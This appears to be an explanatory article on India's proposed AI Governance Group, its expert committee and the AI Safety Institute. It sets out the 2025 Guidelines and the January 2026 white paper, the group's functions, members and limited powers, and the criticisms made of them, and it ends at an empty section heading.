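# India's proposed AI Governance Group and its expert committee

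## The white paper and how India governs AI

Advisers to the Indian government proposed the AI Governance Group (AIGG) in 2025 to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence across ministries and regulators. A committee of specialists, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), would advise it. Both appear in the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, released on 5 November 2025. In January 2026 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser proposed both again in a white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. Three months later the government set up a changed version of the group, chaired by the IT minister.

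India has no general law on AI and no single regulator for it. The Reserve Bank of India deals with AI in banks, the securities regulator with trading algorithms, and MeitY with online platforms, each under statutes that parliament mostly passed for other purposes. The group's task would be to get these authorities to follow one policy.

### The adviser and the status of the white paper

The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) is the government's chief adviser on science and technology. Ajay Kumar Sood, a physicist, held the post when the white paper came out. The PSA runs an advisory office rather than a ministry, so the PSA has no rules to enforce and no regulator to direct. MeitY's Guidelines list the PSA's office among the "advisory bodies", along with the government think tank NITI Aayog. Yet both documents name the PSA as chair of a group whose members would include ministries and regulators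 with their own legal powers.

The white paper is the second in a series. The first, in December 2025, dealt with access to computing power and data, and the third, in March 2026, dealt with Indian foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's web page for the series, *Artificial Intelligence*, has a disclaimer that the papers are explanatory and that their views "should not be construed as formal policy positions of the Office". The official statement of 23 January, which the news agency IANS carried in *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*, uses the term "explanatory knowledge documents" for the papers.

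The white paper is not binding and does not commit even the Office that wrote it. Some press coverage overstated the paper's status. Bansal (2026), in *Why India’s Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*, introduced it as setting out how India intends to govern AI, which is more than the Office claimed. The Guidelines carry more weight because the lead ministry published them, but they are also a committee's recommendations and create no legal duties.

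### The techno-legal approach

Under a techno-legal approach, engineers build legal requirements into the system itself, so that breaking a rule becomes difficult or at least leaves a record. Ordinarily, an authority finds out whether a company has complied with a law only afterwards. MeitY's committee chose the example of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system for sharing personal data that began in finance. If a borrower wants a lender to see her bank statements, she gives her consent through a digital token that specifies the data, the purpose and the period. The bank's software releases the statements only if the token is valid, so nobody has to investigate later whether she agreed.

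The committee considered extending consent tokens to the training of AI models, so that personal data would enter a training set only with permission. It acknowledged that privacy-protecting techniques can lower a model's scores on some benchmarks, and that checking what goes into a model does little to govern what the model does in use. Consent tokens also suit rules with a yes-or-no answer, and whether a lending model treats applicants fairly rarely has one. The committee wanted audits, transparency requirements and sector rules alongside the tokens.

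In the white paper, the Office applied the approach to the whole life of an AI system. Werner (2026), in *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*, reported that the Office divided this into five stages: collecting data, protecting data in use, training and assessing the model, running it safely, and trusted agents (systems that act with little supervision). The Office named risks and matching controls for each stage, but some of the controls conflict. A summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026), a register for company directors, mentions the conflict between fairness and data minimisation. A developer who wants to test a model for caste bias needs data about caste, which a rule of collecting as little as possible discourages. The Office wanted developers to weigh the risks and document such choices rather than follow one rule for every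 case.

That leaves much to the developer's judgement. According to *Flagging governance risks*, an account of the white paper in the Chennai newspaper DT Next, the Office also conceded that many of the tools remain immature, lack common standards and have no formal recognition in law. The lack of legal recognition is especially awkward for a scheme of this kind, because a company that installs one of these tools cannot yet be sure that a regulator or a court will accept it as compliance.

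### Existing laws, and where they fall short

The Guidelines state that a separate AI law is not needed "at this stage", and the Office's white paper also builds on India's existing statutes. MeitY's annexes explain how these laws would apply to AI. Someone who uses a deepfake (a realistic AI-made image or recording) to impersonate another person can be charged under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code of 2023. A company that trains a model on personal data without consent answers to the Data Protection Board under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. The consumer protection authority can order corrective advertising or impose penalties for misleading claims about an AI product.

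Sector regulators (bodies with legal powers over one field) add their own rules. The Reserve Bank has required banks to have board-approved cyber policies since 2016. In August 2025, a committee it set up proposed that banks adopt similar policies for AI and report AI failures in tiers. The insurance regulator's security guidelines are relevant to automated underwriting and claims. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, requires organisations in all sectors to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

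On paper this covers a lot of ground. The fit is looser in places, and the committee pointed to several of them itself:

- The Information Technology Act shields "intermediaries" from liability for what third parties post, provided they do not select or modify it. The definition is wide enough to take in cyber cafes. The committee thought the shield would probably not protect many systems that generate content, and wanted parliament to settle the matter by amendment.
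- A law against prenatal sex selection restricts diagnostic techniques. An AI model that reads radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and the committee asked for a review of the act with that in mind.
- For discrimination by recruitment software the committee listed four separate statutes, on disability, transgender persons, wages, and the Scheduled Castes and Tribes. An applicant whose case falls between them gets little help from the list.
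- The data protection act, on which much of the scheme leans, was not yet in force when the committee wrote, because the government had still to issue the rules under it.

The Office's own criticism in the white paper, as DT Next reported it, was that authorities typically invoke the provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation only after the harm has occurred, and that nothing in those provisions helps to detect or prevent it earlier. Delay is more harmful than usual with AI because once a developer has trained a system or put it to wide use, the Office wrote, "correcting bias, privacy violations or unsafe behaviour becomes extremely difficult". Flaws in the training data also spread to health care, finance and welfare wherever someone builds on the model. Taking down deepfakes one by one is too slow when people can make and copy them in seconds, so the Office wanted persistent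 identifiers that show where content came from, and coordinated reporting of incidents. It also worried about small firms and public agencies that lack the staff to audit the systems they run.

This diagnosis is reasonable, and the government's next step tends to support it. In February 2026, the government amended the rules for online platforms to require them to remove AI-generated content within three hours after a court or competent authority flags it. That is quick, but the remedy still starts only after the content is published.

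A separate complaint is that India's governance of AI is fragmented. "Fragmented" is DT Next's own word in its summary of the white paper, but the complaint appears more clearly in a draft report that MeitY published a year earlier. According to a summary on the film-industry site Creative First, a government subcommittee used that report to criticise the piecemeal way departments and regulators were handling AI harms, while accepting that specialised sectors need specialised attention. The Guidelines committee gave fuller reasons: AI cuts across sectors, regulators have limited capacity, and India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies.

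Late enforcement and fragmented regulation need different remedies. A coordinating group can stop two regulators from issuing contradictory rules and can identify harms that no regulator covers, but it cannot make the police act before a deepfake spreads. The Office relied on technical controls for early intervention, which it admitted were immature.

The government has moved away from the view that existing law is enough. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month to lay the foundation for a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation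 consultation paper within a month* (2026). Two weeks later he said in a speech that AI's risks now warrant a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper is late, and the ministry has cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (6 December 2026). For now, India still relies on its existing statutes and sector regulators.

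### From the 2023 advisory group to the white paper

The idea of a coordinating body goes back to an advisory group that the government set up in 2023, chaired by the PSA and with representatives of the relevant ministries as members. According to the official portal IndiaAI, its task was to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A subcommittee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, did the drafting. According to MeitY's Guidelines, the PSA's group set up the subcommittee, while the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, says MeitY did so on 9 November 2023. USISPF (2025), a forum for US and Indian business, gives that date for the advisory group instead. Either way, the PSA and MeitY were both involved from the beginning.

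MeitY published the subcommittee's draft for comment in early January 2025. Its central recommendation was an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group, which the trade news site Storyboard18 reported would be permanent. According to a Hindustan Times report reposted on the college library blog SFIT Library (2025), the PSA could head the group, and its members would come from inside and outside government to bring in expertise from industry and universities. A Technical Secretariat in MeitY would support the group, staffed by ministry officials, outside recruits, young professionals and consultants.

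The subcommittee wanted this secretariat to build a national database of AI incidents, an idea NITI Aayog had suggested in 2021, and to seek voluntary commitments from industry on matters such as transparency reports and outside testing. Public bodies would have to report incidents from the start. Private companies would only be encouraged to do so, on the theory that firms report more when the purpose is to reduce harm, not to assign blame.

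Reactions to the coordinating body were fairly positive. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, thought it a good approach in principle, since departments had been examining AI systems in isolation. It advised MeitY to draw on incident databases that other organisations already maintained before creating its own. USISPF considered the outside recruits necessary because the ministry lacked the capacity for the job. A new coordinating structure would not by itself fix that shortage of staff and money.

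The ministry extended the deadline for comments by a month, to 27 February 2025, and received more than 2,500 submissions from public bodies, universities, think tanks, companies and individuals. In July it appointed a drafting committee to review them. Ravindran chaired this committee too, and the two other subcommittee members whom MeitY names, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT, also served again. Sharma's presence may help explain why the techno-legal idea is prominent, since the committee's references include an iSPIRT paper on the subject. None of the eleven members is listed as affiliated with the PSA's Office, but the committee kept the PSA as the proposed chair, and Sood wrote the preface.

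The subcommittee's draft concentrated on reducing risk. According to LexisNexis, the drafting committee scaled this back in the Guidelines in favour of promoting innovation with guardrails. Ravindran told LexisNexis that the title was deliberate and that the document was "not AI regulation or anything like that", because the committee did not want anyone to think it would throttle adoption. The 2023 brief, by contrast, had referred to a "regulatory framework".

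The inter-ministerial committee became the AIGG, and the drafting committee suggested only public bodies as members. The outside experts, whom the subcommittee would have included in the group itself, moved to the TPEC, which only advises. The Technical Secretariat was dropped in its original form, and much of the technical work went to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems and studies their risks. The government had already set up the AISI under its IndiaAI Mission, a programme that also funds computing power and Indian models.

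The white paper followed in January 2026 and contains little that is new on institutions. The Office restated the existing proposal for the AIGG, chaired by the PSA, along with the TPEC, the AISI and the incident database. Readers of news reports such as NewKerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), where the plan "centers on establishing an AI Governance Group", could easily think the white paper introduced the group. The Office added an account of technical controls at each stage of a system's life and, Public TV reported, insisted that a policy instrument succeeds only if someone implements it. The AISI was the only one of the three bodies that existed at that point.

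## The AI Governance Group: mandate, members and powers

Most of the 2025 Guidelines' description of the AIGG fits in two pages. The Guidelines give the group five functions, each described in one sentence. To carry out nearly all of them, the group would need staff, information or legal powers that other bodies hold.

### The five functions

The first function is to coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, and to oversee issues that cut across sectors. A bank that uses a chatbot to advise borrowers, for example, would answer to the Reserve Bank as its supervisor and to the Data Protection Board for its use of customer data. If each regulator adopts its own definition of a high-risk system, the bank has to classify the same chatbot twice, perhaps with different results. The AIGG could get the two to agree on a definition before either publishes one. In the white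 paper, the Office emphasised this function most. According to NewKerala, it wanted the group to address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes" and establish uniform standards. The group can only do this if regulators show it their drafts early, which the committee did not propose to require.

The group would also review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that companies answer for breaches of Indian law. This probably means explaining how older statutes apply to AI. But the committee gave much the same job to others. Under MeitY's Guidelines, the AISI is to write guidance notes and circulars on existing law, MeitY is to provide regulatory guidance, and each sector regulator is to guide the companies in its field. The committee did not explain whose guidance would prevail if they differed.

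The committee was also inconsistent about what the AIGG would produce. On deepfakes, it asked the group to study content authentication, meaning ways to establish whether an AI system made or altered a recording. One passage says the group would then make recommendations to agencies such as MeitY, but three pages later the group would "issue appropriate guidelines" itself. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to install a watermarking tool now or wait for the ministry.

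The third function is to oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors. The obvious public candidates are the planned incident database, the safety work of the IndiaAI Mission, and the committee on AI and copyright that the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade set up in April 2025. The AIGG could ask each for progress reports and point out duplicated work. It could not move money or staff between them, because the ministries in charge control both.

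Private initiatives would be harder to oversee. The committee wanted companies to publish transparency reports about the risks of their systems, and to share reports containing sensitive information confidentially with the relevant regulators. The AIGG is not one of those regulators, so it would learn about corporate practice second-hand, mainly from the AISI, which is supposed to send it updates on industry compliance.

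The group's fourth function would be to promote responsible innovation and the beneficial use of AI in key sectors. The committee said adoption is uneven in agriculture, education, health care and public services, and blamed inadequate infrastructure and resources. The AIGG could usefully find out what is holding up a particular application. If developers of a diagnostic tool have no representative Indian data to test it on, for example, the group could take the problem to the health ministry and to AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing datasets. The committee also suggested rewarding companies that adopt voluntary safeguards with incentives such as official certification and access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal immunity), though other bodies would have to grant these incentives.

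The same group would therefore both promote AI and look for its dangers. Governments often combine these roles, which is not necessarily bad, but the committee has already favored promotion. One of its seven principles is that, all else being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint".

The AIGG's last listed function is to study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need for legal amendments. It requires the least cooperation, because a group with competent advisers can study a statute without anyone's permission. The committee thought a comprehensive review of the relevant laws was urgent, and the AIGG could produce one, but a ministry would have to draft each amendment and take it to parliament. The evidence may also be limited, since reporting to the incident database would be voluntary for private companies.

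### Who would sit on the group

The committee called its list of members illustrative and open to periodic review. In full, it reads:

| Category | Suggested members | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | 1 |
| Ministries and departments | Electronics and Information Technology; Home Affairs; External Affairs; Science and Technology; Telecommunications | 5 |
| Regulators and sector bodies | Telecom Regulatory Authority; Competition Commission; Data Protection Board; Reserve Bank; Securities and Exchange Board; Indian Council of Medical Research; University Grants Commission | at least 7 |
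| Advisory bodies | NITI Aayog; Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | 2 |

That makes fifteen seats, or fourteen if the PSA also fills the seat for the PSA's office. The number could easily rise, because the committee listed the last four regulators only as examples, ending the list with "etc."

The AI Governance Group may not be the "small and effective decision-making body" that the committee asked for. About half of its fifteen members would represent regulators and sector bodies, several of which parliament set up to work at some distance from ministries, and each member would have its own legal duties. The government's nearest precedent, a technology group that it created in 2020 under the same chair, had twelve members.

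The list also omits bodies the group would need. It includes the Reserve Bank but not the Ministry of Finance, although the committee's own example of how the system should work made both responsible for implementing the framework in finance. The ministries of agriculture, education and health are missing too, although the group is supposed to promote AI in their sectors. The University Grants Commission and the medical research council, which are on the list, partly cover education and health. The industry department that runs the copyright committee is also absent.

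Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the committee gave roles in AI governance to CERT-In, the insurance regulator, the National Health Authority and two standards bodies. Adding these five and the five missing ministries and departments would bring the group to twenty-five, which is too many for a working group. The usual solution is a small core that invites others when their subject comes up. The word "illustrative" leaves room for that, but the committee did not describe such an arrangement.

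### What it could decide

The committee asked MeitY to set up the TPEC but did not specify who should set up the AIGG, or by what legal instrument. It proposed no statute, so the natural route would be a government order, which ministers can issue, amend or withdraw quickly. The committee wanted a "permanent" body, but only an act of parliament would make the AIGG hard to abolish.

Several other things are missing from the Guidelines:

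- **Money and staff.** The committee asked for adequate resources for the AISI, and for a secretariat to support it. It asked for neither on behalf of the AIGG.
- **Access to information.** The group could not require a company, a ministry or a regulator to hand over documents or answer questions.
- **A way to settle disputes.** The committee set no voting rule, no quorum and no timetable for meetings, and it did not provide for sending a disagreement up to the cabinet.

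The Office's white paper does not appear to fill these gaps, judging by NewKerala's fairly detailed account of its institutional proposals. The law firm AMLEGALS still expected the paper to influence sector rules and government purchasing.

On its own, the AIGG could only set its agenda, adopt a national strategy and settle the wording of its guidelines. None of this would bind a private company, but the group's decisions could still take effect through its members. For example, if the group agreed on a definition of a high-risk lending system, the Reserve Bank could write it into its rules for banks, which would then have to follow it. The group's influence therefore depends on whether members use their own powers as agreed.

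The AI Governance Group could make recommendations on legislation and deepfakes. A proposal to amend the Information Technology Act, for instance, would go to MeitY, which might accept it, change it or not act on it. The committee did not require a ministry to reply to a recommendation or to give reasons for rejecting one. Requiring a reply would have taken little effort and would at least have put refusals on record.

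The group could only discuss enforcement. The Reserve Bank's committee on AI had recommended tolerance towards banks for a first or one-off error by an AI system. The drafting committee noted this and left enforcement strategy to each sector regulator. If the Reserve Bank forgave a bank for such an error but the Data Protection Board wanted to penalise it, the AIGG might be a good place for the two to talk. If they still disagreed, nobody in the group would have the authority to choose between them.

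The term "decision-making body" therefore overstates the AIGG's role. The law firm JSA's client note *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) describes the group more accurately, as a body that coordinates at a high level, sets strategic direction and leaves companies to deal directly with their sector regulators on compliance.

The division of responsibilities between the group and MeitY is also somewhat unclear. The committee made the AIGG responsible for overall policy development and coordination, and MeitY for the "overall adoption and regulation of AI systems". It is hard to regulate a technology without making policy about it, so a strong IT minister could read MeitY's role as permission to act without the group.

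### A scientific adviser in the chair

The committee did not explain why it chose the PSA to chair the group. Continuity may be part of the reason, since the PSA chaired the 2023 advisory group that the proposal came from, but there are better arguments for the choice.

One advantage of having the PSA as chair is independence. The ministries on the list have competing interests in AI. Home Affairs is responsible for the police and internal security, Telecommunications is responsible for the networks, and MeitY must both promote and regulate the technology. If MeitY took the chair, the other members might suspect it of using the group to expand its own remit. The PSA has no comparable remit to expand. The PSA could also follow technical arguments, which would help when members disagree about, say, whether watermarks survive editing.

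The government has trusted a scientific adviser to coordinate ministries before. In February 2020 the cabinet approved an Empowered Technology Group to oversee policy on buying and developing expensive technologies. According to SCC Online's *Cabinet approves constitution of an empowered technology group* (2020), the PSA would chair the twelve-member group. The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Constitution of an Empowered Technology Group* (2020) describes it as an "institutionalized structure" to "lay down, coordinate and oversee" national policies in this area.

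The 2020 group is of limited use as a precedent for the AIGG. It had the cabinet's approval from the start, and the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Standard Operating Procedures (SOP) for the Empowered Technology Group (ETG)* gives it written procedures and makes the PSA's office its secretariat. The drafting committee proposed none of this for the AIGG. The 2020 group's subject matter is also easier. It advises the government on its own purchases and research, such as which obsolete technologies to stop buying, and the government can follow that advice without anyone else's consent. The AIGG would deal with private companies and with regulators that have statutory powers. Even with its easier subject, the 2020 group has functions that are largely to review, advise and recommend, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Empowered Technology Group*.

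The main argument against the PSA is rank. An adviser cannot instruct the Home Ministry to change how the police use facial recognition, or tell the Competition Commission to wait for a common policy. If a ministry ignores what the group has agreed, the PSA can raise the matter with the cabinet or the prime minister, but may not get a hearing. Many of the disputes will also be political. Technical knowledge cannot settle how much surveillance to accept in return for fewer deepfakes, or how to divide the gains from AI between publishers and developers. Ministers, unlike an adviser, answer to parliament for such choices.

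The PSA would also be less independent of MeitY than it appears. MeitY would set up the expert committee that advises the group, and the AISI belongs to a mission that MeitY runs. A chair with no secretariat would get most of the papers for each meeting from MeitY, even though the arrangement was supposed to keep the chair independent of the ministry.

A scientific adviser seems a good choice to chair a group that studies risks and drafts common definitions. But the committee also wanted the AIGG to make ministries do things they would rather not do, and a scientific adviser seems poorly suited to that. When the government created its version of the group in April 2026, it made a minister the chair.

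### Vagueness and self-regulation

Some critics objected to the plan as a whole. Sinha (2025), a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, wrote in *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* that the Guidelines were light on detail and "conspicuously light on accountability and liability questions". Sinha thought that the committee had blamed poor enforcement of existing law without offering any real way to improve it. The committee recommended liability in proportion to a company's role and the risk involved, but also warned against stifling innovation and then turned to self-regulation and the AIGG. In Sinha's view, the committee specifically addressed only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and overlooked facial recognition in public services. Sinha suspected that the plan's main purpose was to have a framework ready for the AI summit that India hosted in February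 2026.

This criticism is somewhat too harsh, because the committee was specific about a few other things, including the law on prenatal sex selection and the outdated definition of an intermediary. But the criticism is fair on liability and the AIGG. The Guidelines say that a company's liability should be "graded" but do not explain what a developer would owe to someone harmed by its system. MeitY more or less conceded the point in a February 2026 summary of the Guidelines, acknowledging that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability and that it is not clear enough how liability should fall on developers, deployers and users.

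Sinha reported that when the Guidelines came out, S. Krishnan of MeitY described the government's light touch as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". The committee's main defence was that existing laws already cover many of the risks, provided that regulators enforce them predictably and on time. That is true of many harms, but it is less convincing where it is unclear how the law applies, as with the liability shield for intermediaries. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reported that a member of parliament asked the government during the 2026 monsoon session whether AI systems qualify for the shield. A junior minister at MeitY replied that it depends on the service, the system's functions and the applicable provisions, which gave companies that run chatbots little guidance.

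The committee also defended its approach as flexible. AI agents may force governments to rethink their methods, and a licensing scheme designed for the chatbots of 2025 could soon be out of date. The committee therefore told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary, and to concentrate on real and present harm. The need for flexibility is a serious argument against a detailed statute, but it does not justify defining the coordinating body so loosely, since a group with a fixed timetable and a duty to publish its advice could still revise that advice as often as it liked.

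The committee presented voluntary measures as a first stage. Companies would adopt codes, standards and self-certification, the results would show what works, and sector regulators could later make some of them compulsory. JSA therefore advised companies to treat this stage as a "strategic window" before binding rules arrive. The prospect of binding rules gives companies a reason to take the voluntary measures seriously.

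The weak point is the move from one stage to the next. The committee did not specify what would trigger it, such as a number of incidents, a low rate of adoption or a date, or who would decide, although this would have been an obvious job for the AIGG. Because private companies would report incidents only voluntarily, those that stood to face binding rules would control part of the evidence for imposing them. AMLEGALS similarly warned that the white paper's reliance on industry self-discipline in the early years requires strong oversight to prevent regulatory capture, in which companies gain too much influence over their supervisors. The firm was otherwise optimistic, and argued that the proposed institutions were more than symbolic because they would create the capacity to audit systems and respond to incidents. That may be right about the AISI, but the AIGG would have no auditors.

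The government no longer opposes a separate AI law, but it still relies on industry to manage AI's risks. By late April 2026, the new coordinating group was preparing to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In October, the IT minister still said that legislation alone could not govern AI and that industry would have to take primary responsibility for the risks (Prokerala, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026).

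## The expert committee and the AI Safety Institute

The AIGG would have no analysts of its own, so it would rely on the TPEC and the AISI for technical knowledge. Both belong to MeitY, which is only one of the group's members.

### The committee as proposed

MeitY's Guidelines recommend that the ministry set up the TPEC with "a small group of experts". The experts would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, potential risks and regulatory gaps, policy developments abroad, and India's AI diplomacy. They would also advise it on strategy and implementation.

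The drafting committee also mentioned two specific jobs for the TPEC. It would support the AIGG's review of the rules on content authentication. It might also work with the AISI, police and other law enforcement agencies to turn incident reports into risk frameworks for critical infrastructure, including energy grids and nuclear plants. This is a lot of work for a small panel, and the drafting committee did not specify how many members it would have, who would chair it, how long they would serve or whether they would work full time. If the experts meet only a few times a year, they are unlikely to write a risk framework for nuclear plants, though they could criticise a draft.

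Some press summaries of the white paper refer to several "expert committees", but NewKerala's fuller report names only the TPEC. The plural may come from the Guidelines, which mention two other bodies that are not part of the TPEC. The drafting committee wanted a panel of international experts to develop standards for authenticating content, and it left copyright to the industry department's existing committee.

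The two documents differ somewhat on which specialists the TPEC needs:

| Guidelines, November 2025 | Closest match in reports of the white paper, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research and development in frontier technologies | AI safety |
| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Machine learning |
| Law and public policy on emerging technologies | Law; public policy |
| National security, including law enforcement | Cybersecurity |
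| Public administration, including current and former officials | None |

Both lists are only examples, so MeitY could follow either and still appoint much the same people. The white paper's list is more technical and includes AI safety as a separate field. This is an improvement, because someone who builds machine learning systems has not necessarily studied how they fail. But cybersecurity is narrower than national security. The drafting committee's security concerns included disinformation campaigns and autonomous weapons, and a specialist in network defence may know little about either. Leaving out former officials would also be a loss, since they can usually tell which recommendations a department can carry out.

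Neither list includes economists, doctors or teachers, although the AIGG is supposed to promote AI in health care and education.

### What advice on law and cybersecurity would involve

Much of the legal advice would be about how old definitions apply to new systems. For example, MeitY told Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology that the data protection act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that the law requires someone to disclose (*Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). But the drafting committee considered the scope of this exemption an open question for AI training.

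Suppose a developer collects millions of web pages to train a model. The act does not cover a CV that a job applicant posted herself, but it probably covers one that a recruiter posted without asking her, and the developer's software cannot easily tell which is which. A lawyer on the TPEC could set out the options for the AIGG: amend the act, publish guidance on what checks a developer should make, or leave the matter to the Data Protection Board. The lawyer should also explain who would gain and lose from each option, and which ministry would have to act.

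According to the drafting committee, the research exception in Indian copyright law covers private, non-commercial use but not research by institutions. A university laboratory that trains a model on copyrighted books could therefore face the same legal risk as a company. The committee leaned towards an exception for text and data mining, with protections for copyright holders. The TPEC could compare the exceptions that Japan, Singapore, the EU and the UK have adopted and advise the group on which would suit India.

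Advice on cybersecurity would cover attacks on AI systems as well as attacks that use them. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, for instance, or alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it. The drafting committee wanted CERT-In's existing reporting system to monitor such weaknesses across critical sectors. An expert could look for patterns in those reports, such as several power companies relying on the same vulnerable model, and recommend what the operators should fix first.

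Some of this advice would also concern diplomacy. In July 2026, S. Krishnan of MeitY said that India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, an effort by the American AI company Anthropic and its partners to secure critical software. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan wanted to use Anthropic's technology to stress-test India's digital systems. He estimated that existing models were enough for 60 to 70 per cent of the testing, which had already begun. A good adviser could tell the AIGG which systems were in the remaining 30 to 40 per cent, how exposed they were in the meantime, and how much India should concede for access.

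### The institute's functions and form

The idea of an Indian safety institute predates the Guidelines. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj 2024) compared the institutes that other countries were creating and examined whether India needed one. Amlan Mohanty later served on the drafting committee. The government told the upper house of parliament that it had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about the institute's scope and operating model (Rajya Sabha 2024). The IT minister announced the institute at the end of January 2025.

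The drafting committee gave the AISI ten functions, which are more practical than the TPEC's. The institute would analyse risks and regulatory gaps, and forecast AI's effects on areas such as privacy, labour and competition. It would draft standards and testing methods with regulators. It would also run training, help companies with voluntary safeguards, promote open tools for testing fairness, and work with private partners to develop tools for law enforcement. It would represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. Finally, it would supply the TPEC and the AIGG with risk assessments, updates on industry compliance and policy recommendations.

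NewKerala reported that the Office went further in the white paper, giving the institute the leading role in testing each sector's AI systems and "ensuring" their safety. Testing alone cannot ensure safety, because it can find faults but cannot prove that there are none. Neither the Guidelines nor NewKerala's account of the white paper mentions a power to stop a company from releasing a system that performs badly in tests.

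Two of the AISI's functions also conflict, because it would both help companies with their safeguards and report to the AIGG on whether those companies comply. If a company asked for help with a weakness, the AISI might later report that weakness to the AIGG, whose members include the company's own regulator. The drafting committee wanted incident reports and sensitive transparency reports kept confidential, but it did not extend that protection to requests for help.

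In the institute's hub-and-spoke structure, a central office sets the direction and partner institutions do much of the work. In 2025 MeitY invited universities, startups, companies, legal bodies and government agencies to become partners, with a deadline of 9 June. According to a notice on the grants site fundsforNGOs, each partner would set up its own "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to carry out the work the institute assigned.

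This is a sensible way to start with little money. India's AI researchers are spread across many universities, and a single office in Delhi could hardly recruit enough people to test systems in all the country's major languages. IndiaAI, the government portal, says the institute is to develop safety approaches relevant to the developing world, and the partners' knowledge of local conditions should help with that.

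The form is less suitable for confidential work. A developer might give an unreleased model to one secure laboratory but would be reluctant to share it with a dozen partners, especially if some were companies. Results from different cells would also be hard to compare unless the hub imposed common methods. The drafting committee recommended a dedicated secretariat for research, drafting and training, and the hub would need one with technical authority.

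### Record, money and access to models

By late 2026, most of the institute's publicly documented work was research by its partners. The Safe and Trusted AI pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, to which the institute belongs, chose eight projects in its first round. IIT Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model. NIT Raipur is studying bias in health care systems, and the non-profit Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms with public participation.

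The second round attracted 420 applications. IndiaAI selected five projects, on subjects including deepfake detection, bias and security testing for generative AI, according to Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection*. This brought the total to thirteen projects. MeitY told the parliamentary committee that the pillar was to develop 25 tools and frameworks.

The government began some of this work before the institute launched. It had chosen the eight first-round projects by the time it answered a question in the Rajya Sabha in December 2024, and it opened the second round that month. The projects are meant to build tools, not to test the systems that Indians already use. When MeitY described the institute to the parliamentary committee, it listed these projects and the hub-and-spoke plan, but no evaluation of a commercial model.

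The institute has been slow to take shape. In March 2026, fourteen months after the minister's announcement, the parliamentary committee still wrote that the institute "will be set up" on the hub-and-spoke model. In October, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). India formally had one by then, but it had evidently made little impression.

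That same month Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to the lack of Indian benchmarks, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions, and the drafting committee had expected the AISI to develop them. Without them, evaluators must use tests from elsewhere. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in Marathi, and a bias test designed around race in America will probably miss caste.

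A small budget is one likely reason for the slow progress. The parliamentary committee's report puts the mission's five-year budget at ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million rupees). The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets ₹20.46 crore (a little over two million US dollars), or about 0.2 per cent of that. The mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. The pillar's budget must cover the research projects as well as the institute, and the ministry did not give a separate budget or staff number for the institute.

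Computing power should be less of a problem, because the institute is part of the mission, which gives researchers and startups subsidised access to more than 38,000 specialised processors. The drafting committee noted that safety evaluations need such resources. But the institute also needs people who can design the tests, and ₹4 crore a year will not pay for many of them.

The AISI's access to a model depends on the developer. If the developer has published the model's parameters, making it an open-weight model, the AISI can download and test it without permission. It can test a closed model through the public interface. The Guidelines give it no right to see a model before release or to examine a company's internal safeguards. At the February 2026 summit, participating organisations made voluntary commitments to strengthen the evaluation of AI in many languages, but these do not oblige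 companies to let the AISI carry out the evaluations.

The government has more influence over Indian developers. The IndiaAI Mission has selected twelve organisations to build foundation models and subsidises their computing costs. It could make testing by the AISI a condition of that support without new legislation. Testing these models would be a good first task for the institute and would give the AIGG some evidence about models the state has invested in.

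### Where the two bodies overlap

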